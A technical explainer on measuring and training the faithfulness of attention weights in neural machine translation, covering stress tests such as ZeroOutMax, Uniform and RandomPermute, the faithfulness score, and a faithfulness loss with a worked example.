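# Training neural models so that their output depends on their attention weights

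## Attention weights and what it means for them to explain an output

In neural machine translation, a single neural network takes in a sentence in one language and generates a translation in another, one word at a time. Most such networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives every source word a weight at each step of the output. Researchers and engineers often treat these attention weights as explanations. If the largest weight was on a certain source word when the network generated a certain target word, they conclude that the network generated the target word because of that source word.

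*Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) gives an example of attention weights that seem to explain an output but may not. A model translates the Czech "je to moorův zákon za posledních sto let" as "it's moore's law for the last century". When it produces "century", its attention is on "sto", Czech for "hundred", which seems a good explanation for the choice. But when the researchers removed all the weight from "sto" and reran the step, the model still produced "century". The weight on "sto" was therefore not necessary for the output, which makes it a doubtful explanation of why the model chose that word.

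### How the weights reach the output

The model in this example is a recurrent encoder-decoder with one attention layer. It handles text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, plus a special token that ends the sentence. A recurrent network processes tokens in order and carries along a hidden state, a vector of numbers that it updates at each token. The encoder does this over the source sentence $x_1, \dots, x_m$ in both directions and joins the two results:

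$$\overrightarrow{h}_i = \overrightarrow{f}(x_i, \overrightarrow{h}_{i-1}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_i = \overleftarrow{f}(x_i, \overleftarrow{h}_{i+1}), \qquad h_i = [\overrightarrow{h}_i ; \overleftarrow{h}_i]$$

The state $h_i$ belongs to position $i$, but it carries information from the whole sentence.

A second recurrent network, the decoder, writes the translation and has its own hidden state $s_t$ at output step $t$. The model compares $s_t$ with each encoder state to obtain an attention score. Moradi (2020), in *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, the thesis behind the later paper, uses the "general" score that Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) had introduced in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, with a learned matrix $W_a$:

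$$a(s_t, h_i) = s_t^\top W_a h_i$$

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{e^{a(s_t, h_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{a(s_t, h_j)}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 over a three-word sentence, for instance, become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The context vector is the sum of the encoder states under these weights:

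$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_{ti} h_i$$

Finally the decoder combines the context vector with its own state and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}(g(s_t, c_t)), \qquad s_t = f_{dec}(y_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, c_{t-1})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written and $g$ for a learned function with one output per vocabulary entry.

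Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p(Y \mid X)$ over pairs of a source sentence $X$ and its human translation $Y$. The loss falls as the model gives the human translation a higher probability. It has no term for what the attention weights mean, so they take whatever values help the prediction. Researchers then score the trained model with BLEU, which measures the overlap between its translations and human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

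Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* so that the encoder would not have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. On English-to-French translation, their model scored 26.75 BLEU, against 17.82 for the same kind of network without attention. The practice of reading the weights as explanations dates from the same paper. Bahdanau and his colleagues plotted the weights as grids, with source words along one side and target words along the other, and took them to show which source positions mattered more for each target word. In one grid, the model correctly aligns "European Economic Area" with "zone économique européenne", where the word order is reversed.

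The formulas show two reasons why that inference is unsafe. First, information about "sto" can reach the output even with no weight on its position, because the encoder reads the sentence in both directions and neighbouring states contain some of that information. (The next word, "let", means "years", so it also supplies half the meaning of "century".) Second, the decoder state $s_t$ is a direct input to $g$, and it depends on the English written so far. After "it's moore's law for the last", "century" is a reasonable guess even without the Czech. Moradi and colleagues expect this second problem to grow in larger models, whose decoders are better at guessing the next word.

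### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. "The model wrote 'century' because of 'sto'" is highly plausible, but the experiment with the weights casts doubt on its faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

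Their paper sets conditions for evaluating faithfulness, four of which matter for what follows. Researchers should state explicitly which property they measure, and use a method that suits it. They should not ask people to rate the explanations, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They should also not score explanations against human-provided gold labels, because a gold label records what the model should have done, and the model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

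This third condition rules out a natural test for translation, which is to check whether the attention weights agree with a reference alignment of source and target words. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) does roughly that by correlating attention with statistical word alignments, and finds that stronger models agree with them more. The result bears on plausibility, but a model can put its weight on the right word and still produce an output that doesn't depend on that word.

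Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that in most work in the area, researchers had looked for a counter-example and then declared a method unfaithful, which they regard as unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means the two will always disagree on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand.

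They also warn against using people's performance as evidence. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

### The dispute over text classifiers

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output began in 2019 with classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories, and only later extended to translation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and inference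 between sentences, mostly with a bidirectional LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) as the encoder.

"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a slight change in a word's input, and with the effect of deleting each word. It uses a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means full agreement. On IMDB film reviews, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for a model with a recurrent encoder and about 0.65 for a much simpler model that encodes each word separately. This difference supports the suspicion that a recurrent encoder, by mixing words together, weakens the link between a position's weight and the word at that position.

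"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing only the attention weights, with the encoder states held fixed, would change a model's output. Shuffling the weights of each text a hundred times often produced only a tiny median change in the output, even where the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. The paper then searched each text for adversarial weights, which were as far as possible from the original ones but moved the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering, and found them for a large share of the texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the model gave a score of 0.01 in both cases. The exceptions included hospital notes in which a model had recognised diabetes. Moving the weights there did change the output, probably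 because a few words are decisive.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the more modest claim that the weights correctly rank the encoder states by their effect on the decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Their four datasets had five or ten categories each. In models that attend over the sentences of a document, the category stayed the same in 84 to 90 per cent of test documents both when they zeroed the highest weight and when they zeroed a random one. When only one of the two changed the category, it was usually zeroing the highest weight, so the weights do carry some information.

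A harder test was to remove states one at a time, from the highest ranked down, until the decision flipped. A ranking that identifies what matters should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights predict importance only noisily. They also cautioned that when a model has many thousands of possible outputs, as in translation, almost any change might flip the decision, so a flip may be too coarse a signal.

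Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* with two objections to the adversarial weights. First, an attention layer computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace ignored those parameters and chose new weights separately for every text, so no actual model had produced them. Second, an explanation need not be the only one possible. Many different weightings can lead to the same prediction when the prediction reduces to a single number and the text averages 179 tokens.

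"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. One keeps the weights equal during training to see whether the task needs attention. On AG News, a dataset of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset can't show whether attention weights explain the output. Another test trains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. In the diabetes task, they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, so the adversarial weights found for that task are less impressive.

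The other two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversary model, with a single set of parameters for all texts, whose loss rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights away. For text $i$ the loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a^{(i)} \parallel \alpha_b^{(i)})$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original model, TVD half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of predicted probabilities, KL a measure of how far apart the two sets of weights lie, and $\lambda$ the setting that balances the two. Such adversaries exist. On IMDB one reached an F1 score of 0.905, level with the original's 0.902, with weights very far from the original ones. Moradi and colleagues later described these adversaries as less accurate than ordinary attention models, which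 the published scores do not bear out.

The adversary's weights, however, worked poorly when the researchers fixed them inside a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. That network scored 0.700 on IMDB with the adversary's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original model's weights. The pattern was similar for diabetes and for a set of film-review sentences, but on a fourth task, which concerned types of anaemia, the adversary's weights did as well as the original ones. So ordinary attention weights usually capture something real about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the original model relies on the weights in the way the heatmap suggests. The reply acknowledges this limit, and says that researchers who want the one faithful account of a prediction should hesitate before taking it from attention.

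Both sides agreed that very different weights can go with the same prediction, but they disagreed about which alternative weights count as evidence, and neither side clearly won. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, criticize both kinds of test. They object that weights altered by hand may be ones that no input would produce, and that an adversary trained with a new loss is a different model from the one being explained. In their own experiments, they remove the supposedly important words and retrain the model. The results suggest that whether attention weights explain an output depends on the model and the task.

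### From testing the weights to training them

If faithfulness varies with the model, a developer can try to build a model that has more of it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, took this step for classifiers and offered a reason why the weights so often fail to matter. In the simplest case the classifier applies a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ to the attention-weighted sum of the encoder states. Since the weights sum to one, the result is the same as a weighted average of the scores that each state would produce alone:

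$$W \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i (W h_i + b)$$

If every state yields nearly the same score, any attention weights give nearly the same output, and they found something close to this. The recurrent encoder had spread information about the prediction across the whole text, so on AG News a single state, taken alone, gave the predicted category an average probability of 0.887. The loss gave the model no incentive to do otherwise, so they added one. Unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter, who saw no necessary harm in predictions that stay the same when the weights are altered, they counted it in favour of interpretability when predictions change, because fewer rival explanations remain.

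Translation needed separate study because, as Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) pointed out in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, a translation model generates a sequence from a large vocabulary and has a decoder, which a classifier lacks. The objection that attention may be unnecessary also has less force for translation, because attention raises BLEU scores substantially. When they deliberately changed the attention weights, which they later called a stress test, many of the translated words stayed the same. The obvious next step was to penalise such unchanged words during training.

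Such training is meant to ensure that a large change to the important weights changes the output. A separate requirement is that a tiny change to the weights should not change the output. If two heatmaps that look identical to a reader can go with different translations, neither is much use as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related requirement, that small changes to the input should not alter the explanation.

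A model's output should stay the same under tiny changes to its attention weights and change under large ones. These demands are compatible, but a model can meet either one and fail the other. A decoder that ignored its context vector would be unaffected by tiny changes but would fail every stress test. A decoder that switched words at the slightest change would pass the stress tests, but its heatmaps would be useless as explanations.

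Faithfulness objectives train a model to change its output when its attention weights change a lot. They raise the loss when the original output stays probable after a stress test. Stability objectives train a model to keep its output steady when the weights change slightly, and raise the loss if the output moves. Moradi and colleagues state that robustness to small perturbations is not their main goal and leave open whether their training improves it.

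## Measuring how often the output depends on attention

A developer who wants a translation model to depend more on its attention weights first has to measure how much it already does. In 2019, Moradi and colleagues did this for a German-English model. They changed the weights used to produce one output word, checked whether the word changed, and repeated this for every word in a test set. In 2020 they turned the results into a score for the whole model.

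In one example from Moradi and colleagues, the model translates a German sentence whose speaker hopes to open up some material to the general public. When it writes "accessible", the largest weight is on "verfügbar", the German word for "accessible". The researchers took all the weight off "verfügbar" and gave "alle" ("everyone") the largest weight, and the model still wrote "accessible". They hold that a decision should not have two contradictory justifications, so they count a word like this as evidence against reading the weights as an explanation.

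### The procedure

The measurement goes through the output one token at a time:

1. Translate the sentence normally. At each output step $t$, keep the decoder state $s_t$, the attention weights $\alpha_t$ and the token that the model produced.
2. Replace $\alpha_t$ with altered weights $\alpha'_t$ and compute a new context vector from the same encoder states, $c'_t = \sum_i \alpha'_{ti} h_i$.
3. Feed $c'_t$ to the output layer together with the unchanged $s_t$, and see which token now has the highest probability.
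4. Record whether the token has changed, put the original weights back, and go on to step $t+1$.
5. At the end of the test set, divide the number of changed tokens by the number of all tokens.

Putting the original weights back keeps the tests separate. If altered weights turned "century" into "year" and the model carried on from there, it would predict every later word from a different English beginning, and one change could count many times. The context vector also feeds into the next decoder state, so it must also be restored. The finished translation is therefore the same as it would be without the tests.

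The test does not change the decoder state $s_t$, which still contains information about the source sentence from earlier context vectors. A word that stays the same when the test changes the attention weights may therefore depend on the weights of an earlier step.

The tests take little compute, because the encoder states and $s_t$ stay fixed and each altered set of weights needs only one more pass through the output layer. Beam search keeps several partial translations, so it sometimes chooses a token that was not the most probable one at its step. The tester should then compare the altered result with the top token under the original weights, or some tokens will count as changed even when altering the weights did not change the top token.

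A token counts as changed only if a different token becomes the most probable. If the probability of "accessible" falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the token counts as unchanged, but a fall from 0.31 to 0.29 can count as a change if "available" has a probability of 0.30. For classifiers, Serrano and Smith recorded changes in the decision and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divergence revealed differences that did not show up in the decisions. Even where the largest weight exceeded a randomly chosen one by 0.4, removing it often changed the probabilities hardly more than removing the other. To get this detail for translation, a tester can store the probability of the original token before and after each change to the attention weights.

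### The three stress tests

It is impossible to test every set of attention weights, so Moradi and colleagues chose three. Let $k$ be the source position with the largest weight at step $t$, and let $m$ be the number of source tokens.

- **ZeroOutMax** removes the weight at position $k$. If the word there was necessary for the output, the output should change.
- **Uniform** gives every position the weight $1/m$, so that the weights no longer favour any word.
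- **RandomPermute** shuffles the weights among the positions, with the condition that the largest weight must land somewhere other than $k$.

If a source sentence of four tokens has the attention weights (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), Uniform changes them to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and RandomPermute might reorder them as (0.10, 0.70, 0.05, 0.15). Of the 24 possible orderings, 6 leave the 0.70 in place, so RandomPermute can use only the other 18.

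Uniform leaves a quarter of the weight on the most important word in this example, but it would leave only a twentieth in a sentence of twenty tokens. It is also a weak test when the original weights were nearly equal, because it changes them very little. RandomPermute usually produces a context vector weighted heavily towards an arbitrary source word. Moradi thinks this is why it leaves fewer tokens unchanged than the other two methods. The misplaced weight brings in misleading information, which can change the output by itself.

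### Whether to rescale after removing a weight

ZeroOutMax has two versions, and the published definitions differ. In 2019 Moradi and colleagues set the attention score at position $k$ to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then gives that position a weight of zero and divides the rest of the weight among the other positions in proportion:

$$\alpha'_{ti} = \frac{\alpha_{ti}}{1 - \alpha_{tk}} \quad (i \neq k), \qquad \alpha'_{tk} = 0$$

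The example becomes (0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17), which again sums to one. In later work, Moradi and colleagues defined the test as setting the weight itself to zero, without mentioning rescaling. Taken literally, this definition gives (0, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), which sums to 0.30.

The two context vectors point in the same direction, but without rescaling the vector is shorter by the factor $1 - \alpha_{tk}$:

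$$\sum_{i \neq k} \alpha_{ti} h_i = (1 - \alpha_{tk}) \sum_{i \neq k} \frac{\alpha_{ti}}{1 - \alpha_{tk}} h_i$$

With rescaling, the test shows whether the model would write the same word if its attention were elsewhere. Without rescaling, the test also weakens everything the source sentence contributes, especially where the original weights were most concentrated. If "verfügbar" had a weight of 0.99, zeroing that weight without rescaling would shrink the context vector to a hundredth of its rescaled length, and such vectors never occur in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled to avoid measuring how a model behaves on inputs unlike any it normally produces.

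The literal version would probably give higher scores. In 2019, Moradi and colleagues set all the attention weights to zero, the extreme case of a shrunken context vector, and 91% of function words and all content words changed. With the rescaled ZeroOutMax, 48% of function words and 85% of content words changed.

The later scores do not show such a rise. Moradi's thesis uses the same German-English test set as the 2019 study, with the same 139,465 output tokens, and its ZeroOutMax scores for the ordinary model are 45% and 81%, slightly lower than the 2019 scores. The two sets of Uniform scores, which involve no rescaling, agree to within a percentage point. It seems likely that the later experiments also rescaled and that only the notation changed. Anyone comparing a new score with the published ones should confirm this in the code that accompanies the 2021 paper.

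The rescaled version is better for new measurements and is easy to implement. In OpenNMT, the toolkit that Moradi and colleagues used, *Source code for onmt.modules.global_attention* already sets the scores of positions beyond the end of a sentence to minus infinity before the softmax. ZeroOutMax only has to add position $k$ to the same mask. Single-token source sentences need separate handling, because ZeroOutMax leaves no weight to rescale and the other two tests cannot change the weights. Serrano and Smith excluded such cases.

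### The faithfulness score

Moradi and colleagues define the faithfulness score of a model $M$ as

$$F(M) = \frac{\text{number of output tokens that pass the stress tests}}{\text{number of output tokens}}$$

A token passes when it changes, and the score $F(M)$ runs from 0, where no token changes under the tests, to 1, where every token does. The 2019 study instead reports the percentage of tokens that stayed the same, so its figures must be subtracted from 100% to be comparable with $F(M)$.

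The score $F(M)$ depends heavily on how the tests are combined. It can be computed for a single test, but the main reported figure uses all three and counts a token only if it changes under every test. Adding a test can therefore lower the score but never raise it, so a model that scores 60% on all three tests may well be more faithful than one that scores 70% on ZeroOutMax alone.

In the 2019 figures, 48% of function words changed under ZeroOutMax, 47% under Uniform and 67% under RandomPermute, but only 32% changed under all three. For content words, the figures were 85%, 89% and 94%, with 79% changing under all three. If the tests were independent, about 15% of function words and 71% of content words would have changed under all three. The actual shares are higher because a word that does not change under one test is more likely to stay the same under the others.

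The result of RandomPermute also depends on the maximum number of shuffles. In 2021 Moradi and colleagues described the test as shuffling the weights "several times until a change in the model output is observed", but they do not give a maximum. A token passes if any of the shuffles changes it, which is a lenient criterion. If one in five of the permitted shuffles would change a certain word, the word passes 20% of the time with one shuffle and 89% of the time with up to ten. Jain and Wallace, who introduced the test, avoided this by taking the median change over their shuffles, which does not grow with the number of draws.

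Repeated shuffling also runs against the purpose of the test, which is to find weights that contradict the original ones and still give the same output. A strict tester would therefore keep shuffling until the output stays the same. The rule may have made little difference, since the 2019 paper describes a shuffle without repetition and its figures for changed words (67% of function words, 94% of content words) are close to those in the thesis (64% and 93%). Still, a tester should fix the number of shuffles in advance and report it. The simplest rule is a single shuffle with a fixed random seed.

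$F(M)$ overstates the share of words for which no contradictory weights exist, because the three tests are a tiny sample of all possible weights. A word that changed under all three might stay the same under a fourth. For this reason, Moradi and colleagues call their count of unchanged words a lower bound.

### What the German-English study found

The 2019 model was a two-layer LSTM encoder-decoder with a vocabulary of 50,000 words in each language. Moradi and colleagues tested it on German-English data from the 2014 round of IWSLT, a yearly speech translation competition. They divided the output into function words, such as "the" and "of", and content words, which carry lexical meaning. Function words, including punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, made up 68% of the output.

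Besides the three stress tests, they tried four other changes to see what the decoder needs from the source sentence. The table gives the share of words that stayed the same.

| Change | What happens to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomPermute | shuffled, largest weight moves | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | all equal | 53% | 11% |
| ZeroOutMax | largest removed, rest rescaled | 52% | 15% |
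| Any of these three | word survives at least one test | 68% | 21% |
| ZeroOut | all set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| LastEncoderState | only the last encoder state used | 20% | 2% |
| OnlyMax | only the largest kept, set to one | 71% | 83% |
| KeepMaxUniformOthers | largest kept, rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |

The researchers found contradictory weights that led to the same word for 68% of function words and 21% of content words, or a little over half of all output tokens. A developer reading a heatmap of this model can reasonably trust it for most content words, but not for most function words.

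The study calls the weights unreliable as explanations, which is fair as a general warning. For content words, though, the output depended on the weights more often than the classifier studies suggested it would. Removing the largest weight usually left the decision unchanged in Serrano and Smith's models, but here it changed 85% of content words. Part of the difference comes from the larger vocabulary, which makes a changed output more likely, as Serrano and Smith had cautioned.

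When OnlyMax put all the attention weight on the most important source position, 83% of content words in the output stayed the same. KeepMaxUniformOthers, which also spreads some weight evenly over the other positions, raised this only to 86%, so most content words need little beyond one particular source position. For function words, the same change raised the share from 71% to 86%. They therefore benefit from general information about the sentence, for which the exact weights matter little.

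These two changes also act as a check on the stress tests. Under OnlyMax the most important word stays the same, so a reader who looks only at that word would give the same explanation as before. Yet 29% of function words and 17% of content words changed. Some of the changes that raise $F(M)$ therefore probably come from disturbing the context vector in general, not from moving attention away from the word that mattered. A later section discusses whether perturbation tests can measure faithfulness at all.

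### Why function words survive

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish two sources of information that a translation model uses at each step: the source context, which is the context vector, and the target context, which is the previous word and the previous decoder state. They expected content words to depend more on the source and function words more on the target. Their example is that English grammar requires "of" after "is fond", whatever the source sentence is. Some function words have no counterpart in the source sentence, so no position would be correct for their attention weight.

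Tu and colleagues scaled down the source and target contexts in a Chinese-English model to test what each contributes. With the source context at half strength, translations became shorter and more fluent but left out more of the meaning. With the target context at half strength, most translations ran to the maximum permitted length, and one repeated "the export of" until it reached that length. They then added a gate, a small learned layer that controls how much of each context the model uses at each step, and BLEU rose from 28.3 to 30.6 on average. The gate was based on the intuition that function words in particular depend on the target context, but they evaluated whole translations and did not test this word by word.

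*Learning to Refine Source Representations for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) examines single words in one sentence translated by one model. A similar gate almost shut out the source sentence when the model wrote "on" and "of", and opened to two relevant source words when it wrote "seeks". The counts by Moradi and colleagues give the idea much broader support, since they cover more than 90,000 function words.

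The counts for individual words suggest that robustness depends mainly on how predictable a word is from the English before it. The function words that most often survived at least one stress test were "'t" (96% of cases) and "'s" (95%). The tokeniser splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", so after "don" the next token is practically certain. "Be" survived in 91% of cases and "of" in 87%, but "this", which a translator has to take from the source, survived in only 42%.

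Some content words behave like function words for the same reason. "Bit" survived in 88% of cases and "course" in 87%, presumably because they mostly follow "a little" and "of". "States", which usually follows "united", survived in 73%. "Really" and "just", which can go almost anywhere in a sentence, survived in 37% and 29%. Moradi's thesis also breaks the scores down by part of speech. In the German-English model, numerals, which are hard to guess from the words before them, are the most faithful category, with a score of 0.84.

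Punctuation only partly explains the high rate for function words. Commas, full stops and sentence endings together make up nearly a quarter of the function words in the study, and about 81% of them survived. The rate for the remaining function words is still about 64%.

But function words do depend on the source sentence. When Moradi and colleagues set all the attention weights to zero, only 9% of function words survived, all of them commas. The researchers concluded that the decoder predicts commas so well that it needs no attention for them. However, 9% of the function words is about 8,500 tokens, and the whole translation contains 8,582 commas, so practically every comma survived. This would also happen if the decoder wrote a comma at every step when given an empty context vector, which it had never received in training. The experiment shows that the decoder cannot work without a context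 vector, but it is probably weak evidence about how it predicts commas.

The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that most function words need some representation of the source sentence, but that the exact weights that produced it matter little. For this model, a heatmap for "of" or "the" is seldom a good explanation of the word. Testers should also report $F(M)$ separately for function words and content words, because function words are the majority of the output and a single average would hide how the model handles content words, which carry most of the meaning.

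### Sentence endings

The end-of-sentence token deserves separate treatment because translation models sometimes produce it too early and leave part of the source sentence untranslated. A developer trying to find out why would naturally look at the attention weights at the last step to see which source word seems to have triggered the ending.

In the German-English study, attention weights would usually have been a misleading guide to why the model ended a sentence. The model wrote the end-of-sentence token 6,748 times, and in 94% of these cases it also did so with contradictory weights in at least one of the three stress tests. It would therefore very probably have stopped at the same point with its attention on other source words. Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention weights to debug early endings. The 94% covers all endings, most of which were presumably in the right place,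 and they did not test premature endings separately. Their advice is still sound, because nothing in the study suggests that the weights are more informative when the model stops too early.

They attribute this to the decoder keeping count of the translation's length. They rely on earlier research that found hidden units doing this in translation models, and did not look for such units in their own. Their other results only partly fit this explanation. With the last encoder state as the context vector, the decoder still produced 99% of the endings and 98% of the full stops, but with all weights at zero it produced none of the endings. The decoder seems to need a reasonable context vector to end a sentence, although almost any will do.

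When Tu and colleagues scaled down the whole source context, their translations became shorter, and in one example the model dropped the phrase "in the first two months of this year". So a model that stops too early may be giving the source sentence too little influence compared with its own English output. You cannot detect this from the attention weights, because they always sum to one, however little the decoder uses the context vector.

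## Writing the faithfulness loss

$F(M)$ measures how much a translation model depends on its attention weights, but a developer can't train on it directly. Gradient-based training calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. $F(M)$ counts changed tokens, and a tiny change in a parameter almost never alters that count.

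Suppose that after ZeroOutMax "century" still has a probability of 0.60 and "year" has 0.30, so the token counts as unchanged. If training brings the two to 0.48 and 0.42, the output depends more on attention, but $F(M)$ is the same. It changes only when "year" overtakes "century". Its gradient is zero everywhere except at that jump, where it is undefined, so gradient descent can't optimize it. Moradi and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth quantity, the probability that the model still gives to its original token after a stress test. They hoped that $F(M)$ would rise as this probability fell.

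### Right answers and right reasons

The idea of adding a second term to the loss came from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which sought classifiers that reach the correct answer without relying on accidental features of the training data. One test used images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary digits scored 55% on the test images with patches, because it had learned to use the patch's shade.

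Their remedy needs a person to mark which inputs should not matter. The marks form a matrix $A$, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if input $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$. The loss is

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n,k} -y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd} \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

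The first term is the usual cross-entropy over classes $k$. The middle term penalises the square of the output's sensitivity to each marked input, and the last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. Ross and colleagues advise choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms have a similar size, which meant 1,000 in most of their experiments.

Moradi and colleagues kept the structure of one term for accuracy and one for reasons, but their second term needs no human annotations and does not depend on whether the reason is right. If the model attends to the wrong source word and its output really depends on that word, the term does not penalize it. Ross and colleagues trusted their explanations (the gradients) and trained the model to change its reasons, whereas Moradi and colleagues distrusted the attention weights as explanations and trained the model to make them accurate.

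The two losses also push in opposite directions. Ross and colleagues considered making the response to relevant inputs large, but chose to make the response to irrelevant inputs small, partly because nobody knows in advance how large the response to a relevant input should be. A faithfulness objective has to require a large response, so whoever writes one must decide how large.

### The formula

The total loss is the cross-entropy plus a faithfulness term with a weight $\lambda$. For one output token it is

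$$\ell_t = -\log p(y_t \mid s_t, c_t) + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid s_t, c_t^{(k)})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token in the human translation and $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's most probable token under its original attention weights. The index $k$ runs over the three stress tests, and $c_t^{(k)}$ is the context vector under the altered weights of test $k$. Moradi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and the test weights $w_k$ to 0.5 for ZeroOutMax, 0.375 for Uniform and 0.125 for RandomPermute.

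They tuned their settings on validation data and give no other reason for these three numbers. Their order does match how strict the tests are. In Moradi's thesis, the ordinary models changed the fewest tokens under ZeroOutMax and the most under RandomPermute, so the largest weight goes to the test that these models fail most often.

The sign of the faithfulness term is easy to get wrong. The term adds the log-probability of the original token under the altered weights to the loss, so minimising the loss lowers that probability. The cross-entropy has a minus sign in front of its logarithm, so minimising it raises the probability of the correct token under the original weights. When the model's prediction is correct, both terms concern the same token, and training should make it likely with the original weights and unlikely with the altered ones. Reversing the sign of the faithfulness term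 would train the model to keep its output however its attention weights change. A stability objective also trains the model to keep its output, but only under slight changes.

The workshop version that Moradi and his co-authors presented in December 2020 omits the minus sign from the cross-entropy. Minimising the formula as printed would train the model to avoid correct translations. The thesis and the 2021 paper have the correct sign.

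In outline, the calculation for a batch of training sentences is:

```
logp  = log_softmax(g(s, c))          # original attention weights
y_hat = argmax(logp)                  # a constant, no gradient
faith = 0
for w, c_alt in [(0.5, c_zom), (0.375, c_uni), (0.125, c_perm)]:
    lp    = log_softmax(g(s, c_alt))[y_hat]
    faith = faith + w * clamp(lp, min=-2.5)
loss = mean(-logp[y_ref] + 1.0 * faith)   # over real tokens, not padding
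```

Some choices in this outline are not in the published description. Moradi and colleagues write the cross-entropy for whole sentences and the faithfulness term for a single prediction. Both terms have to be averaged the same way, or $\lambda = 1$ will weight them differently from one batch to the next. For RandomPermute, drawing one new shuffle per training step is the simplest choice, since each sentence then gets a new shuffle every time it comes up.

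They also don't specify whether gradients should flow back through the altered weights. This barely matters under Uniform, because the weights are the constant $1/m$ and the faithfulness term can act only on the encoder, the decoder and the output layer. The other two tests derive their altered weights from the original ones, so if gradients flow through the altered weights, the model can also lower the loss by changing where it attends. Cutting the gradient there confines the term to how the model uses its context vector, which is closer to the stated aim.

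### One token worked through

Suppose the model correctly writes "century" with a probability of 0.9. That probability falls to 0.6 under ZeroOutMax, 0.4 under Uniform and 0.05 under RandomPermute. Moradi and colleagues limit the size of the logarithm of these probabilities to 2.5, which affects only RandomPermute.

| Part of the loss | Probability of "century" | Logarithm | After the limit | Weight | Contribution |
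|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroOutMax | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.5 | −0.26 |
| Uniform | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.375 | −0.34 |
| RandomPermute | 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.50 | 0.125 | −0.31 |
| Faithfulness term | | | | | −0.91 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.9 | −0.11 | | −1 | +0.11 |
| Total | | | | | −0.81 |

The total can be negative, unlike cross-entropy, which never goes below zero. With these settings the lowest possible total for a token is −2.5, which requires a probability of 1 under the original weights and very small probabilities under all three tests.

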